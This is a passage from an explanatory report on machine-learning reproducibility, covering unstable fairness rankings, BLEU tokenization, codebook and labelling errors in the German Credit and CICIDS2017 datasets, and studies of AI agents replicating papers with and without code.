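It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The formula also works backwards, so it can turn the published averages into a typical move (the square root of the average *d*²):

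| Ranking | Mean correlation between combinations | Typical move |
|---|---|---|
| By F1 | 0.747 | 2.7 places |
| By equalized odds difference | 0.04 | 5.2 places |
| Two random orders | 0 | 5.3 places |

The fairness ranking under one combination was therefore almost useless for predicting the ranking under another. In one case, the second-fairest model became the second-least fair when the combination changed. The F1 rankings were much steadier, but models still typically moved nearly three places. That is enough to change the winner, though the averages do not show how often that happened.

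In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues used algorithms designed to reduce unfairness, and different measures of accuracy and fairness. The fairness rankings were again unstable.

### Why the fairness rankings disagreed

The F1 rankings were unlikely to change. Moving the boundary between "young" and "old" clients doesn't change the clients or their decisions, and F1 is calculated without using the groups. Only the dataset version and the removal of the protected column from the features could affect F1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that preprocessing in general leaves accuracy rankings unchanged.

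Fairness scores, by contrast, depend directly on the groups. A model may find young and old clients equally well but miss more married clients than single ones. Rankings by age and by marital status would then differ because they measure different things, and both could be right. The average of 0.04 mixes such pairs with pairs that differ only in how age is coded. The pairs that differ only in age coding would better test whether small undocumented choices matter.

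Chance also affects fairness rankings more than F1 rankings. Suppose 1,000 clients in a test set signed up, and 50 of them belong to the smaller group. If a model finds half the sign-ups in each group, the standard error of its true positive rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7 percentage points, in the smaller group, but only 1.6 points over all 1,000. On average, the 13 models spanned a range of 10 points in fairness, compared with 20 points in F1. Errors of several points could easily change the fairness ranking, although testing the models on the same clients and averaging over ten splits would remove some of the noise.

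Simson and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Rankings were steadier when they measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often the model predicts a sign-up in each group. They attribute this to larger samples, because demographic parity uses every client in the test set, while the true positive rate uses only those who signed up. But they do not report how well the fairness rankings agreed between different splits of the same version, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from preprocessing rather than chance.

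Small groups probably also explain the most dramatic result in *One Model Many Scores*. The paper trained models to predict who has public health insurance in the United States, then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The evaluations differed in whether they merged racial groups, whether they excluded small groups, and whether they tested on everyone or only on some people, such as residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the smallest racial category held about 0.01% of the data, and if only one member of a group has the outcome, the group's true positive rate must be 0 or 1. The result is still a good reason to ask for a full description of the groups, since a researcher could choose the evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair.

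### Steps that favour one kind of model

When preprocessing changes the features, it can also change which model is more accurate. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression with decision trees on a dataset about the promotion of 118 firefighters. Without scaling, logistic regression often got fewer than half of its predictions right, while the decision trees did equally well with and without scaling.

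Scaling affects the two models differently because of how they learn. The team trained logistic regression in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the size of the numbers in a column, so a column with large values can disrupt training. A decision tree only checks whether a value is above some threshold, and rescaling a column just moves the threshold. Roth found that it makes no difference whether researchers scale before or after the split, but this does not contradict the explanation, because all his models received scaled data. An accuracy below 50% should make a replicator suspicious, but a smaller drop in accuracy would be harder to notice.

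Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, suspect that a published comparison of bias-reducing methods handicapped one method, LAFTR, in this way. The comparison used one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with a separate yes-or-no column for each category. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS, which had the fewest categorical features and therefore gained the fewest extra columns. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the encoding. When they varied the training settings instead, the method that had won the original comparison lost its clear lead on a dataset of census records. Full documentation of the data would not have revealed that the result depended on those settings.

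Other preprocessing steps seem to matter less. About 7% of the records in the same census dataset have missing values, and Schelter and colleagues found no significant effect on one fairness measure whether they deleted those records or filled the gaps. *One Model Many Scores* tested all 61,440 combinations of nine design decisions. How the groups were balanced in the split and where the cut-off for a positive prediction was set explained about 77% of the variation in fairness. No effect involving scaling, or the grouping of ages or incomes into bands, explained as much as 1%. These results come from two datasets, so papers should still report these steps, but they suggest that a replicator should check the groups, the split and the cut-off first.

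### One translation, several scores

In machine translation, unreported preprocessing made it hard to compare systems across papers. Researchers usually score a system by BLEU, which counts how many sequences of one to four words in its output also appear in a human translation, called the reference. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the shares of matching sequences of each length, the usual formula is

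BLEU = BP × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>,

where BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Papers multiply the result by 100.

A program has to split text into tokens before it can count words. It might treat "rich-text" as one token or split it at the hyphen, and the choice changes how many sequences match. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions using three common ways of splitting the text. The scores differed by about 1 BLEU point on average and by as much as 1.8.

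The largest difference was for German to English, where the same translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokenizer and 33.0 with the official tokenizer of WMT, an annual translation conference. Ignoring capital letters as well raised the score to 34.2. A reader who found 31.2 in one paper and 34.2 in another would conclude that the second system was much better. Readers cannot correct for the difference by adding a constant, because for English to Russian the official tokenizer gave a lower score than the popular one (32.0 against 33.3).

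Post points out that these differences are often larger than the gains that papers report for a new method. He looked at seven influential papers and could not tell which settings four of them had used. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Many researchers also did not specify which version of the 2014 English-to-German WMT test set they had used, the one with 2,737 sentences or the one with 3,004.

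Post scored only one system, so he did not test whether changing the tokenizer in the same way for two systems would reverse their ranking. His results apply instead to cases where researchers copy a rival's score from an earlier paper and compare it with their own.

To fix this, Post released a program called SacreBLEU. Researchers give it the plain text of their translations, and it does the rest of the processing. It also downloads the reference translations for standard test sets, so users cannot alter them by accident, as Post had once done in his own work. It prints a short line for the paper that lists the test set, the tokenizer, the treatment of capitals, the number of references and the program's version. According to *TensorBLEU* (2025), SacreBLEU has become the gold standard for published scores.

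The printed line is still necessary, because SacreBLEU has settings of its own. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "STADT2*" for "city". One sequence of glosses scored 25.61 with the default tokenizer and 10.18 with tokenization off, the setting the paper recommends. The default tokenizer had split symbols from the labels, turning 7 tokens into 11, and the fragments produced extra matches.

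### Should a sound result survive such choices?

There is some truth in the objection that a method's win means little if it depends on one coding of age, however well that coding is documented. This is also why Gundersen values replications that vary the data.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) further support the sceptic in *Bias Begins with Data*. They compared seven bias-reducing methods on 44 datasets, using the same documented preprocessing rules for all of them. Varying the protected attribute produced 136 test cases. The ranking of the methods still varied widely between cases, and no method won consistently. Many published claims about the best method would therefore probably not have held on other data, however well the papers had described their own.

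If a second team follows every original step and gets a different winner, the original result may have come from an error or from luck. If the winner changes because the team coded age differently, the original result may still be repeatable but apply more narrowly than the paper claimed. It may even be the right result for a bank that wants to know whether it treats clients over 60 fairly. A team that does not know the original coding cannot tell these cases apart.

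*Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that replicators list the steps a paper leaves out, implement at least two defensible versions of each, and report how much the results differ. They should also check whether a step affects some groups more than others, since it may distort the comparison between groups while hardly changing the overall score. The omissions don't affect the paper's main claim if the same method wins with every version; otherwise, the claim needs to be qualified.

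If the published winner comes first in only one of many versions, however, this is weak evidence that the replicator has found the original preprocessing. Suppose that 13 equally good models are ranked at random under seven versions of a dataset. The chance that a particular model comes first at least once is

1 − (12/13)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 43%.

The fairness rankings in the Bank Marketing experiment were nearly this unrelated, so a replicator who tried all seven combinations would have a good chance of seeing the published winner rank first in at least one by luck.

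## What happens when a dataset's own description is wrong?

A team replicating an experiment may know the dataset's version, preprocessing and split, and still be misled by an incorrect description of the data. Some of these errors make the replication fail. Others do not affect the score, so the second team can match the first team's result exactly while repeating its mistake.

### Four faults and their effects

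A dataset is mis-specified if its description does not match the data that researchers used or misstates what the values mean. How this affects a replication depends on the error and on where the replicating team gets its data.

| Fault | The second team has the same file | The second team has another copy or rebuilds the data |
|---|---|---|
| The name or version belongs to a different file | Same score, credited to the wrong data | Probably a different score |
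| The codebook gives wrong meanings | Same score, same wrong conclusion | The same, unless the copy comes with a correct codebook |
| Labels or computed columns are wrong | Same score, same hidden error | A different score, if the team rebuilds them correctly |
| Someone changed or withdrew the file | Same score, but only if the team kept an old copy | A different score, or no replication at all |

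Datasets that share a name can differ in content, as the German Credit loan dataset shows. Two packages for the programming language R each contain a dataset called "german". R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}* describes a corrected version. The version in R Documentation's *german {gamclass}* still has the original codes, although its help page lists the report that corrected them among its references. OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* is a third variant, whose creator found the original codes almost impossible to understand, converted them into readable text and left out several columns. The corrected data itself has two entries in the repository that distributes it, including a 2020 "update" cited in *South German Credit Data*, the help page of another R copy. Similar confusion may explain some of the five mismatched datasets among the 22 studies that Gundersen and colleagues repeated.

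According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), the makers of HIKARI2021, a collection of network traffic, released a newer version with more recordings and revised labels that no longer include "Probing", one of the four original classes. Someone replicating an earlier experiment would notice a missing class. If the makers had only relabelled a few thousand records, she would see a different score without knowing why, unless the original paper gave a version number or a checksum.

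### German Credit and its codebook

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, of which 700 went well and 300 did not. Its compilers included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank really had. Twenty columns describe the borrower and the loan, and the usual task is to predict which loans went bad. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted 35 articles on fairness that used it, more than any other dataset except Adult and COMPAS.

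Hans Hofmann gave the usual version of the German credit dataset to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a large public collection of datasets, in 1994. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, based on a copy from the University of Munich and other German-language sources. Its UCI entry, *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors in the coding information" of the old version. The columns have German names, such as *gastarb* for foreign worker, so somebody probably mixed up the meanings while matching German codes to English descriptions. The entry gives no date for the errors.

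The foreign-worker column has two codes, and the old codebook had them the wrong way round. It made 963 of the 1,000 borrowers foreign workers, when the true number was 37. That should have looked odd to anyone who counted, but a model gives no sign of it. Let *x* be 1 for a borrower whom the old codebook calls a foreign worker and 0 for anyone else. With the correct meaning, the column becomes *x*′ = 1 − *x*. Logistic regression multiplies the column by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, and

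*b* + *wx* = (*b* + *w*) − *wx*′.

The model gives every borrower the same prediction under the old codebook and the corrected one, so a replicator who uses either gets exactly the original accuracy. The correction changes only the interpretation. If the first team wrote that foreign workers are worse credit risks, the data supports the opposite.

### Why nobody can recover the borrowers' sex

Grömping could repair the foreign-worker column by swapping two meanings. Another column combines sex with marital status, and no new codebook can separate them. The corrected codes are:

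| | Single | Married | Divorced or separated | Widowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Women | 4 | 2 | 2 | not listed |

Code 2 covers single men as well as women who are married, divorced or separated. The old codebook listed only the women under this code. It also included a fifth code, for single women, which does not occur in the file. Researchers who trusted the codebook would have concluded that a bank had lent money to 1,000 people, none of them single women.

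To use sex as a protected attribute, researchers took code 2 to mean women and the other codes to mean men. This puts an unknown number of single men in the women's group and all the single women in the men's group. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 70% of women, whatever their marital status. If half the supposed women are men, and a tenth of the supposed men are women, the measured rates are

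0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% for "women", and

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% for "men".

The measured gap is four points, although the real gap is ten. In general, if a share *s* of the first group and a share *t* of the second are misplaced, the measured gap is (1 − *s* − *t*) times the real one. It changes direction if *s* and *t* add up to more than 1. Nobody knows *s* for German Credit, so the published gaps can't be corrected.

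Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021, all published after Grömping's report, that still used sex from this dataset as a protected attribute. They call this a problem of sparsity, meaning that the right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. An audit of papers might not catch the error either, because a paper that plainly names sex as its protected attribute would pass under the grading that Simson and colleagues used.

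The harm from a wrong description depends on how researchers use the data. If a team only wants to know which of two algorithms sorts coded records more accurately, a wrong codebook does no harm, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the codes mean. Their meaning is essential in fairness research, where a team can't show that a method treats women better if the column it uses doesn't separate women from single men.

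### A "clear encoding" in 2026

The old version of German Credit is still in use. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose a way to check whether a bank's data about an applicant omits anything the applicant would consider relevant. They chose German Credit over Adult and COMPAS partly because, in their view, its features have "a clear encoding". A reader who knows about the correction might take this as a sign that the correction had worked.

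However, they cite Hofmann's 1994 file as their data, and they cite Grömping's report only for the dataset's presence in R packages and as an example of research on data quality. Their sample record uses the old wording, describing a 21-year-old as "female:divorced/separated/married" and a foreign worker. According to the corrected codebook, this person was not a foreign worker and may have been a single man.

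Elstner and Potthast had six language models write loan applications based on these records, 30 for each borrower. The foreign-worker column has only two values, so reversing it makes it wrong for everyone, and all 30,000 letters come from prompts with the wrong status. This probably does little harm to their own results, which mostly concern how much information a letter adds to the record, whether or not the record is true. But they published the letters for others to use, and a researcher who used them to compare foreigners with natives would have the two groups reversed. Checking the letters against the records would not reveal the mistake, because both contain it.

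### CICIDS2017 and its broken connections

Sometimes only the codebook is wrong, but in the CICIDS2017 dataset the data itself was wrong. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the traffic over five days in July 2017, on a test network where some machines attacked others. Researchers use the dataset to train intrusion detectors, which are programs that distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic.

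The institute published the raw packets, the small units in which computers send data, and a set of tables made from them. Most researchers use only the tables. Each row is a flow, meaning the packets that two machines exchanged in one connection. A program called CICFlowMeter grouped the packets into flows and computed about 80 columns, such as the flow's duration and average packet length. Each flow has a label, either "benign" or one of 14 kinds of attack.

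Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the packets and the program's source code. They found three serious faults:

- CICFlowMeter ended connections too early. Under TCP, the protocol that most of these connections use, a connection closes only when both sides have sent a packet marked FIN. The program closed the flow at the first FIN, and the leftover packets became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments, which say nothing about whether an attack took place, made up 25.9% of the dataset.
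- The labels depended only on addresses and times. Any connection between an attacker and a victim in the right period counted as an attack, even if it had failed and carried no data.
- One of the attacks did not work. A tool called DoS Hulk was supposed to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but this version asked the server to close them.

Engelen and colleagues rejoined the broken connections, then applied the label "attempted" to attack flows that carried no data from the attacker. At each stage, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The table shows its F1 scores for some kinds of traffic. Cross-site scripting is an attack that plants code in a web page, and Slowhttptest is a tool that overloads a server with slow requests.

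| Traffic | Flows, original | Flows, final | F1, original | F1, connections rejoined | F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on websites | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

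Overall accuracy was 0.99 at every stage. Botnet flows make up only 0.07% of the original total, so a model could miss all of them and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Readers of a paper that reported only accuracy would therefore have seen no sign of a problem.

The higher scores are weaker evidence for the corrections than they seem, because the corrections also changed the test. Two thirds of the botnet flows were connections that the controlling machine had refused, and the botnet score rose after Engelen and colleagues relabelled these as benign. This decision is debatable, since a computer is still infected when its controller refuses the connection. They argue that a detector which examines each flow separately cannot tell these refused connections from other failed ones.

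The features the model relied on are better evidence than its scores. On the original data, it recognised botnet traffic by RST packets, which abort a connection, so it was detecting failed connections. It also distinguished the leftover fragments of different attacks by quirks of the attack tools. For Slowhttptest, the score hardly moved when more than two thirds of the flows disappeared, but the model went from relying on a worse cue to relying on the time between packets, as a human expert would.

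The published correction also contains an error. Engelen and colleagues' table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but the counts for the individual attacks imply only 9,103. The number of benign flows fell by exactly 447,362 when the researchers rejoined the connections, so somebody probably put that figure in the wrong row. A replicator who checked a correct relabelling against it would think the relabelling had failed.

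### Later corrections

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, tried to regenerate the published tables from the packets and found it impossible, because the code for the earlier version of CICFlowMeter that produced them is not available and the software that assigned the labels is proprietary. They also found 34 wrongly computed columns in the published tables. The later version of CICFlowMeter swapped some counts, putting the number of PSH packets, which deliver data, in the column for SYN packets, which open a connection, and vice versa.

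Swapped columns, like the reversed codes in German Credit, don't affect a model's score, but they mislead anyone who tries to explain the model. Engelen and colleagues report that the SYN count helped their model separate leftover fragments from normal flows. If their copy of the program had the same fault, the model was using the PSH count.

Rosay and colleagues wrote a new program to build the flows, relabelled them, and compared seven methods on the old and new data. They used equal numbers of benign and attack flows.

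| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rebuilt | False alarms, original | False alarms, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.90% | 99.96% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Decision tree | 99.88% | 99.92% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.31% | 99.95% | 1.10% | 0.10% |
| Neural network | 99.10% | 99.72% | 1.58% | 0.12% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97.72% | 99.83% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
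| Linear support vector machine | 96.98% | 99.50% | 4.33% | 0.38% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 88.10% | 96.59% | 22.12% | 6.35% |

The ranking barely changed, with two pairs of neighbours trading places, but the practical conclusions changed more. On a network with a million benign flows a day, quadratic discriminant analysis would raise about 41,500 false alarms a day according to the original data and 800 according to the rebuilt data. A security team would reject a detector with the first false-alarm rate but might well accept one with the second. The two tests used different flows, so part of the improvement may again come from an easier task.

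Rosay and colleagues also noticed that many "benign" flows from Thursday afternoon looked like port scans, in which an attacker tries one port after another to find a way in. They could not confirm this without the labelling software, so they left out the whole afternoon. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022), Lanvin and colleagues report mislabelled attacks, duplicated packets and packets in the wrong order. They label 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans in their version of the dataset.

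Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, built two more versions with different software. "The corrected CICIDS2017" can therefore mean several files, which disagree about how many attacks there were:

| Version | Password guessing on websites | Cross-site scripting | Port scans on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,507 | 652 | 0 |
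| Engelen and colleagues | 151 | 27 | 0 |
| Rosay and colleagues | 1,360 | 661 | afternoon left out |
| Lanvin and colleagues | 151 | 27 | 64,185 |
| Pekar and Jozsa | 151 | 27 | 63,957 or 71,262 |

Rosay and colleagues included connections without data, which probably explains most of the difference in web attacks. They had doubts about their own count for cross-site scripting but kept it. Pekar and Jozsa's two figures for port scans depend on whether a FIN or RST packet ends a flow. Engelen and colleagues follow the TCP specification, while commercial monitoring tools usually end a flow at the first such packet, so neither rule is simply wrong.

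Pekar and Jozsa also found that Engelen and colleagues' repair had introduced a new fault. The repaired program marks a flow as finished but keeps adding packets to it for a while, so some flows contain more than 100 FIN or RST packets. In Wednesday's data, 40,779 flows have more than two RST packets, and 94% of these are attacks, compared with 35% of all flows that day. A model could learn to treat this by-product of the software as a sign of an attack, just as the earlier model had used leftover fragments.

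Yet random forests scored well on all five versions that Pekar and Jozsa compared. They see this as a sign that the method is robust, but also warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data. The warning seems more important, because researchers can't use the score to distinguish good data from bad if it is about the same on both.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The port scans show how far a shared error can go. Engelen and colleagues' version has about 2.27 million flows. If the later teams are right, some 64,000 of those labelled benign are attacks. A perfect detector would flag them all, and the test would mark each one as a false alarm. Its accuracy would be

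1 − 64,185 / 2,266,916 ≈ 97.2%.

The random forest scored 99%, higher than a perfect detector would, which it could do only by learning to repeat the labelling error. A second team that trained the same model on the same file would also get 99%, and their result could meet Gundersen's strictest standard for replication, which requires the same output for every record. This would confirm that both teams had done the same calculation, but not that either had measured how well the model detects attacks.

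Agreement across datasets can have the same weakness. Rosay and colleagues found traces of the CICFlowMeter faults in all five datasets that the Canadian institute had made with the program. One of the five is CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CICIDS2017. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines the two together and documents further errors. A detector that does well on both could be exploiting the same fragments in each, so the two results are not independent tests.

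People found these errors by comparing the data with outside sources, such as German documents or the original packets. Simple plausibility checks would also have raised suspicion. For example, Pekar and Jozsa counted about 1.4 million entries with negative values in the original CICIDS2017 tables, in columns such as flow duration, which cannot be negative.

Corrections spread slowly. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists many of the errors that users had reported in CICIDS2017 and its successor. But *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls CICIDS2017 a top standard and says it has more than 2.8 million flows. That figure fits the original dataset, which has 2,830,743 flows, but none of the corrected versions in the table above, so the paper very probably used the faulty data.

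*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release and removes exact duplicates and flows that have the same values but different labels. This leaves 7,695 port scans. The corrected versions have at least 159,000, so about 95% of the scans were copies of another flow or had a conflicting label. In a random split of the uncleaned data, a large share of the port scans in the test set would probably have an exact copy in the training set. None of the earlier corrections had removed this source of leakage.

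Researchers could correct CICIDS2017 repeatedly because the institute had published the raw packets. German Credit has no comparable raw data. Besides the column that hides the borrowers' sex, the repository entry describes loan amounts that someone transformed by an unknown formula before releasing them. The transformation kept the amounts in the right order but changed the figures in marks, and the original values are no longer available.

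## Does data documentation matter more than code?

Gundersen and colleagues concluded from their 22 replication attempts that data documentation matters more than code documentation. This is plausible because a programmer can usually rewrite a lost script, but nobody can work out the original loan amounts in the German Credit dataset from the published ones.

Their claim applies only to studies that shared code or data. Among those studies, poorly documented data was associated with failed replication, but poorly documented code was not, provided the code was shared. They still call sharing both code and data "extremely important", because they replicated 86% of the studies that shared both and 33% of those that shared only data. Their claim therefore does not justify withholding code, even when the data is well documented.

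### Why a missing data fact is harder to replace

Faulty code often gives itself away. It may crash, and if it doesn't, a replicator can compare it with the paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had AI agents (language models that plan, write and run programs on their own) repeat results from 100 machine-learning papers. They describe several repairs that the agents made to released code:

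- The evaluation script for TabDPT, a model for tables, crashed on five datasets with more than ten classes. An agent traced the fault and patched it, and all four published values came out within 0.002.
- The paper on TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks, used 0.9 for one setting. The training script never passed the setting on, so the program silently used 0.5. An agent noticed, corrected the script and got a score of 98.90, against the published 98.89.
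- Someone had renamed an option in the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the way language models train, so the new method never switched on. An agent found this by comparing the code with another copy in the paper's supplement.

The last repair was graded a success, but it reproduced only a small part of the new method's advantage. The published error was 25.76 with the new method and 26.73 without it, while the agent got 24.93 and 25.07. The agent's first figure was close enough to the published one to earn the grade, but the advantage shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. Each version ran only once, so chance may explain the difference.

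In the TAMI and LayerNorm cases, the agent could compare two accounts of the same experiment. When a team doesn't record how it selected its data, there may be nothing to compare. If the team drops 2,000 patients without saying so, a second team's program will run without errors on the wrong records and produce a believable score. A published patient count would show the second team that patients were dropped, but not which ones.

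The earlier evidence fits this argument. Raff successfully programmed the methods of 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, while Johnson and colleagues could not exactly match any of the 31 hospital cohorts they rebuilt from selection rules. The comparison is rough because Raff did not need an exact match to count a success.

Data documentation does not always matter more than code. An unreported choice inside an algorithm can be as hard to recover as an unreported data filter, and a replicator who is unsure which of two ways a column was coded can try both. It matters more whether anyone wrote a detail down, and whether a wrong guess about it would be detectable, than whether the detail concerns data or code.

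### Code faults appear only where there is code

The main objection to the ranking is that the code problems and the data problems come largely from different groups of studies. A replicator can notice poor comments or an unclear program version only when a study shares its code, and Gundersen and colleagues replicated six of the seven studies that did. Almost any fault in that group would therefore look harmless. Their tables don't show which study had which problem, so what follows is inferred from the totals.

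Of the 18 entries for code problems, 16 concern readable code, and only one of these belongs to a study that the team could not replicate. If all 16 come from the seven code-and-data studies, about two would fall in the one unreplicated study by chance alone. The other two entries concern compiled programs. The team counted those studies as data-only and replicated neither.

Four studies left out the random seed, and all four were successfully replicated. If all four were among the seven studies that shared code, the probability that none of them would be the one that failed to replicate is 3/7, or 43%, by chance alone. This result is therefore not evidence that leaving out the seed is harmless, let alone helpful.

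With only one failure in seven studies, the comparison could hardly have come out otherwise. Even a fault found only in the failed study would have had a one in seven chance of occurring there by luck. The studies do support the more modest conclusion that competent people can work around code faults. They averaged more than two recorded code faults each, again assuming that all 16 entries are theirs, and the team still replicated six of the seven at least in part.

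The difference between the groups also makes data problems look worse than they may be. Since only one code-and-data study failed, at least four of the five studies with a mismatched dataset must have shared only their data, and so must at least three of the four with an undescribed split. Two thirds of the data-only studies failed to replicate in any case. If all five mismatches were in that group, the chance that all five would fall on failures is

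10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13 × 7/12 × 6/11 ≈ 0.084,

compared with 0.0175 when the calculation ignores code sharing. For the four undescribed splits, the chance rises from 0.045 to 0.15. The evidence still points towards data documentation, but much less firmly.

### Shared code is also a record of the data

The team may have recorded so few data problems in code-and-data studies because the code had solved them. Even an uncommented script can show which file, records and split the researchers used. If so, some of the 86% success rate is due to good data documentation in the form of code, and documenting data and sharing code partly overlap.

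Code can even reveal errors in the paper. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that checks papers against their code and data. One AI-written paper on catalysts reported using a program called SciBERT to convert descriptions of materials into lists of 768 numbers. Its code never loads SciBERT and instead uses a different program, which produces lists of 384 numbers. A team with only the paper would have prepared the data incorrectly and had no reason to suspect it.

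Based on cases like this, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* treating code as the authoritative record of what researchers did, and the paper as the explanation of why. This is sensible for filters and splits, but code won't show that a codebook is wrong or that somebody edited the data by hand.

*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), an opinion piece, objects to the weight that reviewers give to code, which they often take as a sign that the work is reproducible. It argues that shared code may make an experiment easier to rerun but creates new problems for independent checks, and that conferences should not force authors to submit it.

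### One hundred papers, with and without code

*RECLAIM* is the most direct recent test of how much shared code helps. For each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one published result in advance, normally from the experiment needing the least computation to support the main claim. They gave each AI agent the paper, everything its authors had released and a limited amount of computing time. The agent had to reproduce the result by running an experiment itself. For most papers, its result had to fall within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% if they gave none. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs from their logs, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

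The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Each agent tried each paper once. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so an agent that has them can skip the training.

| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | Code and data, no weights (33) | Data, no code (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
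| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% |

The best agent in each column reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers, respectively. Across all four agents, missing weights made almost no difference, but missing code halved the success rate. The effect of missing code agrees with the gap that Gundersen and colleagues found between code-and-data and data-only studies.

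But the columns contain different papers, because the original authors decided what to release. The 33 experiments without code needed an estimated total of 630 hours on a high-end chip, compared with 143 hours for the 34 with everything. Agents scored lower on experiments that needed more computing, even though they left most of their computing time unused, so some of the drop may have little to do with code.

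The low rates are also a poor guide to what AI can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. A stronger agent would presumably do better in every column, and its rate might drop less when it has to write the program itself.

None of this measures the value of data documentation. The agents could get the data for every paper, and the researchers did not grade how well the papers described it. To measure documentation's value, they would have to give agents the same paper and data twice, once with the codebook and the list of test records and once without.

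The closest evidence in *RECLAIM* is a count of the agents' mistakes. In 38 of the 400 runs, the main mistake was measuring the wrong thing, which could be the wrong dataset, split, trained model or scale. By this classification, data errors were the main problem in at most about a tenth of the runs, unless some were counted in other categories. In 63 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked it against the paper's numbers. The count also doesn't separate mistakes caused by misleading papers from those caused by careless agents. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description contradicted the paper, so the agent was not always to blame.

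### Forty-eight social-science papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science, withholding the original code. Human teams had already reproduced the papers' results with that code, which is a strength of the design. If an agent fails, the cause must be the description, the data it received or the agent itself, because the published numbers do follow from the original code and data.

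A language model first summarised each paper's methods and removed the numbers from its tables. The agents then received the summary, the blank tables and the data, and wrote programs to fill in the tables. They had no access to the original code, the paper or the results. The researchers tested seven combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

Regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another and in which direction, were the most common kind of number in the tables, making up about a third of the total. The agents got the direction (the sign) right for between 75% and 91% of the coefficients they produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%, so the weakest combination of model and program did only a little better than that. The best combination, GPT-5.4 running in a program called OpenCode, also came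 within 1.96 standard errors of the original value, using the original standard errors, for more than 80% of its coefficients. It left about 14% of the coefficients it attempted blank, and counting those as failures lowers its 91% to roughly 78%.

Data without code was therefore enough to recover the direction of most results, though often not the exact values. This success rate is much higher than the 33% for data-only studies in the 22-study replication, but a standard regression is easier to program from a description than a new learning algorithm, and these papers had already passed one check.

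To find out where the differences came from, the team used another language model to compare each agent's program with the original. The model attributed the largest share of differences to incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the code in the papers, followed by the agents' mistakes, missing data, and errors in the summaries.

This ranking is shaky. When people checked 53 of the differences, they confirmed that 49 were real. They agreed with the assigned source for only 33 of those, were unsure about it for ten, and rejected it for six. Two people who independently judged the same 27 cases agreed on the source in only 48% of them. The category for incomplete papers also combines data facts, such as how a variable is coded, with choices of statistical method, so we can't tell from it how many failures better data documentation would have prevented.

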